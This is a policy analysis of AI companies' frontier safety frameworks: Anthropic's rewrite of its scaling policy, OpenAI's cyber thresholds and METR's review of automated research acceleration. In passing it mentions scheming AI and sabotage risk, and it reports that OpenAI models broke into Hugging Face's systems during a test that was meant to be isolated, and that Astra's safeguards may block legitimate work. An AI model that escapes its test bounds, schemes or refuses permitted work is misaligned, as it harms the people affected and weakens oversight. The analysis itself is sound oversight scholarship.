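In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) proposes replacing broad thresholds with a standard list of precursor abilities, the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Companies could begin to agree on a list through the Frontier Model Forum, and standards bodies could later make it official. Each company would then state which abilities on the list would lead it to add safeguards. Pistillo also proposes that companies pause if a model has certain precursors and they cannot make a solid argument that it is safe.

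Narrow skills are easier to test than "significant help". A shared list would let outsiders compare companies, and it would give earlier warning, since a model would acquire some of the skills before others. Pistillo considers the objections that experts may not understand AI abilities well enough to write the list, or may never agree on it, and that an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. Another objection is that companies might do better to define phrases like "meaningful help" more precisely. Pistillo replies that the list can start with the skills experts already agree on, and others can be added later. That answers the objection about speed fairly well, but there is a more serious problem with how much a list can prove.

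If a model lacks a precursor skill that an attack requires, evaluators can tell without an eight-week trial that the model could not carry out the attack alone. But the zone of ambiguity arose because models had stopped failing tests for these skills. Once a model has every skill on the list, evaluators still have to find out whether it can combine them well enough to matter.

Progress on individual steps can be a poor guide to progress on the whole task. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of people with models than without completed each of 21 steps. A standard list built from those steps would have shown progress almost everywhere, yet people with models were no more likely to complete the core tasks. Improvements that don't look alarming individually can also combine into a large one. If a model made each of three independent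 steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become about 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

People can also make up for what a model lacks. Pistillo illustrates the proposal with scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. An AI acting alone is stuck if it lacks an essential skill, but a novice with a chatbot can turn to a video, a textbook or an acquaintance for whatever the model lacks. There is therefore hardly any skill that the model itself must have.

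The list would therefore move much of the ambiguity from the tests to the rule for combining their results. That could still be an improvement. For example, a company might promise to add safeguards once a model had any three of five named skills, each with a published test and pass mark. The choice of three would be somewhat arbitrary, like the 0.08 percent blood alcohol limit for drivers, but outsiders could check whether the company had kept its promise.

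*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a less drastic change. Companies would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks that stop people from making weapons. Anthropic already adds safeguards between thresholds, case by case. If each warning level came with its own safeguards, outsiders would know in advance which ones to expect. The levels would be less useful for deciding whether to halt development, because a company whose model had reached every warning level could still dispute that it had crossed the red line.

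## Do thresholds change what companies do?

The best evidence that thresholds change behavior is the set of classifiers Anthropic built for its biology threshold. Anthropic says it developed them to comply with the ASL-3 standard and that some other companies now use similar filters against biological weapons. OpenAI also credited its framework in August 2026, saying it had "already guided us through other capability transitions", such as the approach to its High threshold in biology the year before.

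Both companies are describing their own policies and would like them to look effective. Still, the timing fits Anthropic's account. In October 2024, seven months before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic published a plan for four layers of protection: limiting access, running classifiers in real time, monitoring conversations afterward with slower, more thorough tools, and responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

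A written requirement would also help because classifiers need work from people all over a company. Engineers have to build them into the systems that run the model and keep their running costs low. Other staff have to deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked and decide who deserves an exemption. Partners that offer the model on their own platforms have to apply the same rules. Most of these people have other priorities, and some may doubt the danger. A public requirement backed by leadership settles whether the work matters, so a team that delays it has to explain why.

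### Would the classifiers exist anyway?

Anthropic had reasons besides the threshold to build classifiers. An attack planned with its chatbot could ruin the company, and its researchers might have worked on jailbreaks even without the policy. Showing that the threshold led Anthropic to build them would require evidence of what the company would have done otherwise.

Internal records would be the most direct evidence. They might show that managers moved staff to the classifiers because of the policy, or that a launch date slipped until the classifiers worked. Without such records, outsiders could check whether a company's protections grew faster for dangers with a threshold than for dangers without one. But companies tend to set thresholds for the dangers that worry them most, so they might have worked harder on those anyway. Comparisons between companies can mislead too, because if a company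 without a threshold copies a filter from a company with one, the two will look alike even though the threshold caused both filters.

Anthropic's compliance record is limited evidence of whether thresholds change what companies do. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. These lapses were small, but no model that year needed the stricter safeguards, so complying was fairly easy.

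Insider security was a harder test. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security no longer had to stop any sophisticated insiders. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Protecting a model's weights from skilled employees who have permission to use them is very difficult, and Anthropic may have had no realistic way to do it in time. But the amendment made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. The policy seems to have pushed the company hard on classifiers, which were feasible, and much less on insider security.

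Thresholds also put less pressure on companies once the safeguards exist. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that describes the model's tests and risks), Anthropic wrote that it may analyze whether a model has crossed a threshold in less detail when adequate safeguards are already in place, because the question is then "less load-bearing" for its view of the risk. A skeptic would say much the same about thresholds in general.

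### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic was much further from having the safeguards its higher levels required. Its old policy described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund read this as implying a pause whenever the safeguards fell short. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed that language. It also changed RAND's security level 4, which is meant to stop theft by states, from a future requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry.

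Anthropic gave three reasons, which reinforced one another. Its evidence of danger was too ambiguous to persuade others, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. It cited RAND's finding that level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

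According to Williams and Freund, the rewrite changed the starting point for Anthropic's future safeguards. It did not weaken any safeguard already in use. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it might relax if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections when the cost is comparable.

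Anthropic never promised to pause under all circumstances. Its first policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Many companies could plausibly fit that description.

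Using the clause would still have been awkward, because Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest heavily in pressing the US government to act. Williams and Freund also point out that a company relying on such a clause has a reason to argue that its own model adds little risk, even when it adds a lot.

The rewrite also partly tests whether the threat of a pause affected what Anthropic did. Anthropic replaced the threat with the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls ambitious but achievable. By April 2, less than six weeks later, it had met two of them by launching its security projects and finishing an internal report on how its rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. It later met its goal on jailbreaks almost three months early. So a company can apparently get safety work done on time without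 the threat of a pause. But Anthropic had chosen goals it expected to meet, and one of them only required launching projects, which is easier than finishing them. Meeting these goals is therefore little evidence of whether it would have built protection against theft by states, which its policy no longer requires.

### The incentive not to declare

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the primer on if-then commitments, led the rewrite. According to Williams and Freund, he defended it in detail, arguing in part that burdensome consequences for reaching a threshold discourage a company from admitting that it has done so.

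Suppose a company's next threshold requires security that would take years to build. If its staff conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, the company has to stop while its rivals continue. The public gains little, because the evidence is too ambiguous to convince governments or other companies. Everyone assessing the model knows that a "yes" would badly damage the company and seemingly help nobody. This can affect the result even if nobody lies, because staff make dozens of small judgments, such as whether a test was realistic or whether the safeguards are on track, and they can lean slightly toward "no" on each one.

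The more a promise costs a developer, the larger the penalty needed to make the developer keep it. In the earlier worked example, a penalty above 7.3 was enough to make the developer add safeguards that cost it 60. Suppose the promise had instead called for a pause that cost the developer 500 and prevented all the harm. After a positive test, releasing the model without safeguards would do about 66 units of expected harm, so a developer that cared about this harm as much as its own money would still need a penalty of more than 434 to make it pause. If outsiders had only an even chance of showing that it should have declared the threshold crossed, the penalty would have to exceed 868. Losing some trust and a few employees is unlikely to cost that much, so the developer would probably keep a moderate promise but evade a drastic one.

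After the rewrite, Anthropic did become more willing to say that its models were near or over a threshold. Its wording on known biological weapons grew firmer between April and August 2026, as we would expect if the argument is right. But its models also became much more capable in those months, which would have made such statements more likely under any policy.

The argument about the incentive is convincing, but it doesn't show that the company had to drop the consequence. An outside judge with no stake in the company could decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. That judge would not have the same reason to say "no", though the company would still control much of the evidence. Anthropic says that well-established organizations to review its reports more broadly don't yet exist. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for instance by committing to work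 with them.

### Was the pause ever a commitment?

Some critics say that a promise a company revises as soon as it becomes hard to keep was never a commitment. They say Anthropic employees described the policy as binding the company in advance, and that people relied on this to decide where to work or whom to trust. Some think Anthropic should now call its goals intentions. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding, despite the escape clause, and failed to correct that impression.

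Several critics consider the old policy unworkable and think it was better for Anthropic to announce the change early than to break the policy quietly when a model was ready. They still want the company to face consequences for breaking its word. These views are compatible because public anger is one of the few penalties for breaking a voluntary promise. If people excused every reasonable-sounding revision, no company would have much reason to keep its next promise.

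Defenders of the rewrite answer that a new kind of policy was bound to need major changes, and that people should judge each change on its merits. They also point out that the rewrite took about a year, so the company could hardly revise the policy whenever it liked. A rigid promise can force a company to spend money and attention on the wrong protections.

If a commitment is something a company can't abandon without significant consequences, the promise to pause had some force, because Anthropic lost trust by dropping it. But Anthropic evidently thought a pause would be worse than that loss. "Never a commitment" is therefore close to the truth about the pause, but wrong about the classifiers, which the same policy probably helped bring about.

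The timing also looks bad. On February 24, the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered a larger jump in ability than most earlier models. The model probably did not cause the change, since the rewrite had been under way long before and Anthropic later judged the model to be below its thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. But the promise the company gave up no longer concerned only distant systems.

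Williams and Freund, who write for the research institute GovAI, reach a mixed verdict. They first reacted rather negatively, mainly because dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

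They also value the new reporting, especially on models that only Anthropic's staff can use. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they think it could have promised more, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness. If so, the race to the top that Anthropic hoped to start in 2023 could become a race to the bottom.

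### A model withheld without a threshold

Six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic restricted a model far more than its policy required. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a small number of partners, for cyber defense. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this ability to find and fix flaws, but attackers could use it to exploit them.

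Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber operations. The old version listed them as an ability under "active assessment" but never as a formal category, and the February rewrite removed the listing. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision to limit the release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements" and was based on the cyber findings.

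However one reads that statement, Anthropic's list of thresholds did not include the danger that first led it to withhold a model from general release. The statement could be taken as proof that the policy failed to catch the most dangerous model the company had built. A milder reading is that the policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, and that Anthropic handled a lesser danger by other means. The system card supports this reading, since Anthropic judges in it that catastrophic risks remained low.

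Before letting staff use an early version of the model widely, Anthropic also held a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. The company had never done such a review before. It says the review was a response to early signs of the model's general ability, and does not tie it to any threshold.

The policy did impose a smaller requirement for this model. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed its own deadline for doing so. If that is right, Anthropic voluntarily took a burdensome step but was late with an easy one that its policy required.

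The original restriction lasted about nine weeks. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic expanded the partner program on June 2 to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards for broader use, and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later, the US government intervened on national security grounds and Anthropic suspended access.

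### A threshold declared and a model released

In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its High threshold for cyber capability but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. OpenAI's assessment next changed in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company decided whether to treat the model's cyber ability as High. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and gave each test a "canary threshold", or warning mark. Earlier models had missed at least one threshold, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it said it could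 not rule out High ability and treated the model as High.

The new model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on some tests but not others. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. It scored 90 percent on the consistency test, up from 87, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. It matched its predecessor in professional hacking contests. Irregular, an outside security lab, found it better at attacking networks (86 percent against 68) but slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72 against 75). It also failed every challenge in one of Irregular's hardest sets.

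This uneven improvement led to a large change in safeguards. OpenAI added a two-stage system to monitor conversations, tracked each account's risky behavior over time, and sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model. It also required people who often used the riskiest abilities to verify their identity. OpenAI says several teams spent months on these measures, which suggests that the approaching threshold affected its work well before the declaration.

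OpenAI released the model to the public on the day of the declaration, and anyone who logged in had the advanced cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing the model without safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which the group said OpenAI's own framework required for a High cyber rating. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this interpretation but called its framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said that only some models with High cyber ability needed the extra safeguards.

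Because OpenAI had declared a capability level and published what that level required, outsiders could make a specific accusation under a law that requires companies to follow their frameworks. But the wording was vague enough that OpenAI could respond by explaining what it had meant.

### Astra and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI responded more strongly to its Critical threshold in August 2026. It concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra and announced this the next day. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all its own uses of Astra as an agent, including during training.

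OpenAI had reasons for caution besides the threshold. In July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to a letter from state attorneys general (2026), the test was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The attorneys general sent the letter on August 4, three days before OpenAI's warning about Astra, and said they intended to take "decisive action".

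Some of the effects can be separated. OpenAI says it paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of the breach. It held back some larger training runs for future versions even longer, and resumed one on August 28 after setting new security requirements. The pause on Astra work that didn't meet the stricter controls followed the threshold judgment. The delay to Astra's release is harder to attribute, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the breach and Astra's abilities as reasons for strengthening its safeguards, and legal pressure may also have contributed.

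The breach also shows how a threshold can make people less careful with models below it. When OpenAI introduced its current framework, it said that only Critical models need safeguards throughout development. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test, was rated High, which is below Critical. OpenAI had turned classifiers off for the test, and it believes the safeguards it used for the public would have prevented the breach. Someone estimating the risk directly would have asked what a hacking agent without those safeguards could reach if the test environment failed, whatever the model's rating.

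OpenAI released Astra broadly on September 3, but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned customers that Astra's protections might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

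By then OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, most of which dated to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both companies revised their policies as their models approached the highest levels. OpenAI at least declared that the model had crossed the threshold under the old definition, and said it had met that definition's requirements before releasing the model.

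### Judgment with and without a named level

The two companies reached similar arrangements. Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold, offered the public a safeguarded model and vetted partners a less restricted one. OpenAI, which had a Critical threshold, offered the public Astra with safeguards and planned to give defenders access to Astra's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's first step was stricter than anything OpenAI did with a finished model. Evidently, a company can notice a danger and hold a model back without a named level, and declaring a level doesn't guarantee that the company will hold the model back.

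This is some of the best evidence for the skeptic, but the comparison is rough. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.3-Codex were different models, and Anthropic had found a striking leap in Mythos Preview's ability, which made caution easier to justify. Withholding a model also attracts attention. If a company without a threshold saw worrying test results and released its model anyway, outsiders might never learn that it had faced a decision.

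Anthropic's policy on cyber would not have stopped the company from releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April, and it set no conditions for offering a similar model to the public in June. People who thought the nine-week wait was too short or too long had no published standard to appeal to and had to trust the company's judgment. That judgment seems to have been good in this case but might be worse under stronger commercial pressure.

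OpenAI's thresholds made its decision easier for outsiders to see and question. Outsiders could read the definition of Critical more than a year before Astra, and they had almost four weeks between the first warning and the release. They could also ask whether the company had kept its promises, but they could not get a clear answer because OpenAI decided for itself whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

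## Automated AI research: a threshold redefined as models approached it

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024, changed it four times over the next two years, and declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Few thresholds have such a detailed record, so this is a good case for judging whether a company is refining a definition or changing it so that its models don't meet it.

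Anthropic singles out AI research because AI that speeds up the development of better AI could lead models to gain the abilities described in the other thresholds faster than anyone could test for them or build safeguards. The threshold also covers other fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests models only on AI research, which it finds easier to assess and expects models to be good at.

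### Five wordings in two years

Anthropic's record of changes describes the successive versions.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| March 2025 | Lower level: AI that can "fully automate entry-level AI research work". Higher level: AI that can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". |
| February 2026 | AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
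| April 2026 | The same doubling, now explicitly of the pace at which AI capabilities improve and not of researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | As before, but a steady or slowing pace does not count, however much AI contributes to it |

Under the March 2025 version, a model reached the lower level if it could do a junior researcher's job, even if the overall pace of progress had barely changed. Anthropic would then have had to write an "affirmative case" describing the most pressing ways a model with bad goals could do harm and how the company had dealt with them. When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, it removed this lower level and kept something close to the higher one.

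Readers later pointed out that fitting two years of progress into one could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic said it meant the pace at which capabilities improve.

The July question was harder. Suppose good ideas are running out, so that progress would fall to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools restore it. AI is then doubling the rate of progress, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. A steady pace gives no particular reason to expect that. The company conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

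Under the current text, Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or AI progress could undergo a "dramatic acceleration", for which the policy sets these conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
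- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, which gives a 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress raises that gain to 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

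If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain instead of their usual 3-fold one. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the company needs three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

Its researchers have to speed up by more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more with a simple economic model in which researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally. If computing power stays the same, the rate of algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labor, so tripling that rate takes the equivalent of nine times as much labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times at the start, rising to perhaps ten times after several months because a faster company uses up its easiest ideas sooner.

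In the same model, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and the yearly gain would rise from 9-fold to about 14-fold. This company would have crossed the threshold on one reading of the February text, but it would be only about a fifth of the way there on the reading Anthropic chose in its April clarification.

### A survey of sixteen employees

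Until the February rewrite, Anthropic had to show that each new model could not do an entry-level researcher's job. Its automated tests no longer helped to show this once models had mastered most of them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it admitted that ruling out a crossing now took judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do when it released the previous model. Much as with biological weapons, the company did a large part of what a crossing would have required without deciding that one had happened.

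The conclusion about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which Anthropic also used in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey, whose most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

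Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on these employees, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Even a friendly follow-up biases a survey if it goes only to people who gave worrying answers, because people who misread the question and answered too low get no chance to correct the mistake.

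METR also doubted that the employees could answer the question well, because its own experiments had shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. It objected to the report's logic too, because a model could speed up progress enormously without fully automating research. For example, it might run every experiment and write all the code while people chose the direction of the research. This objection mattered more because the policy that took effect on February 24 addressed the pace of progress, while the survey question was about replacing a junior employee.

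METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. So Anthropic reached the right conclusion, but part of the evidence for it did not exist when the company had to decide.

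Among other improvements, METR recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time. By then, Anthropic's system cards had begun to include a measure of the pace of progress. The technical notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain how it works. Anthropic combines results from hundreds of benchmarks, covering about 300 models, into one score per model. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty together with each model's ability, so it can compare models that took different benchmarks. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a possible turning point and another to the scores after it. If the second line is twice as steep as the first, models are improving twice as fast.

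### An estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", so the company concluded that it had not met the threshold. SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was less confident of this than before.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, used its figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one early indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

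In the example of the company with a 9-fold yearly gain, an acceleration of 1.97 would raise the gain to about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a full doubling. Choosing different safeguards for the two would make no sense, and the measurements are far too rough to tell them apart. A skeptic could fairly cite this as a case where the label left out information that the number contained. But the published figure of 2 also gave METR something to check. If the policy had referred only to "substantially" faster progress, an evaluator who found 1.97 could not have shown how close the company was to the line.

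METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, the date the report covered, but agreed that the models at that time posed a low risk of catastrophe. These judgments are compatible because METR regards the threshold as an early warning. If the pace of progress doubles, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner, even if current models still lack them.

The review was part of a larger investigation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees but did not use the unreleased models itself.

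Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. A figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's index, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

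Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger this report has called thezvi, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Including the scores of unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. An outsider who watches only public releases may therefore be unable to tell whether the company is near the threshold.

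METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, though Cotra observes that it is close to the tenfold gain in labor that the simple model requires.

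These findings do not quite settle whether Anthropic crossed the policy's threshold. METR compared the new pace with that of the preceding year and a half, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that fastest pace was 20 percent above METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But AI may already have been speeding up research during METR's baseline period, in which case 1.9 would be too low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from its report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

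Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. This fits the policy, because publishing ways to accelerate research would add to the danger the threshold is meant to address. The redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

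### Met by expectation

Anthropic reported its position in the documents it filed for its planned public share sale. In the first, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. In the amended version of November 2, it added that this had already happened. It also said there that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

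Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 10. Zinner compared the three filings and found that Anthropic declared the threshold met in this one, citing its general pace of progress and "what we expect from future models". Anthropic also removed its statement that it had not designated any current model.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic had said that the model did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Both documents can be right, because the policy counts a doubling even if Anthropic only expects it. This rule makes sense because a faster trend shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would declare the threshold met too late to prepare.

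But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or give a size or date for the expected speed-up. METR also could not discuss some of the evidence, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Anthropic made its declaration earlier by relying on evidence that outsiders could not see.

A company normally has reason to avoid declaring that it has reached a safety threshold, but a share sale also gives it a legal reason to mention risks early, because investors can sue over those that the prospectus leaves out. *IT之家's Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前 (2026)*, a Chinese news report on the November 2 filing, adds that skeptics may see talk of self-improving AI as promotion. METR's finding of about a doubling makes it unlikely that the declaration was only advertising, but does not explain why Anthropic made it that week.

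### What the declaration triggered

The consequences in the policy are lighter than the word "threshold" may suggest, and the wording leaves doubt about which of them now apply.

Anthropic's plans for security research, logging and testing apply at this threshold, but the company had already started much of this work. Logging has become more urgent because, as Anthropic warned in its filing, people might lose track of some research processes as AI takes them over.

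Anthropic requires external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold. That requirement fits poorly with a test based on acceleration, because the test measures a company's pace of progress, to which several models may contribute. The declaration may therefore have left no specific model for the requirement to apply to.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in any case, and Anthropic had already let METR review the August report. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027. If Anthropic determines before then that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research than the models it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

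Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead also covers a model over this threshold that it "will imminently develop", so a declaration based on future models could meet that condition. But Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor is close. It seems unlikely to have this, since Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has been describing a similar acceleration. So the promise probably does not bind Anthropic at present.

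In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said that it was still assessing the data and that further reports would follow. Eight days earlier, it had said it was considering a change to its policy to keep people in control of the development of its most advanced models. By early December it had not published a revised policy.

### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may differ in how much AI speeds up their work. They may also measure it differently, since METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. AI can also contribute a lot while the pace of progress stays steady. In July Anthropic considered a case in which AI does a great deal of the research but only keeps progress from slowing down.

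Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerated research does not specify how much faster progress has to become, so an outsider cannot tell how far DeepMind is from reaching it. For Anthropic, an outsider could calculate a value of 1.97 against a threshold of 2.

### Refinement or moving the line

People who suspect Anthropic of moving the threshold can cite the timing of its changes. Anthropic removed the lower level two weeks after admitting how hard that level had become to rule out. The July wording took effect on the 8th, a week before the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible. By the time Anthropic declared the threshold met, it had dropped its general promise to pause, so the declaration committed it to much less than it once would have.

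The April and July changes seem more defensible on inspection. Researchers' productivity is a poor measure of progress, as the employees' estimate of a 12-fold speed-up shows, and Anthropic was right to exclude it. The July change probably did not affect the August verdict, because it excludes cases where progress is steady or slowing, and Anthropic's was speeding up. The definition also counted acceleration that Anthropic only expected, which the company would be unlikely to include if it wanted to avoid ever declaring the definition met.

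Another change did make the threshold harder to reach. The February text used progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, while the current one uses the fastest sustained pace achieved without much help from AI, which is presumably faster than the average for those years. Anthropic said in April that its edits did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

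Removing the lower level is the hardest change to defend. The current policy says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards, and Anthropic had an earlier one until February. Admittedly, the survey shows that the lower level was not easy to measure, and Anthropic now discusses the risk of sabotage in its Risk Reports whether or not a model can do a junior researcher's job. But if Anthropic had kept that level, it would have had to keep stating publicly, for each new model, whether AI could do the work of its most junior researchers. Outsiders would then have had a warning based on the models Anthropic already had, before it made a declaration based on models they could not see.

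## Continuous risk assessment as the alternative

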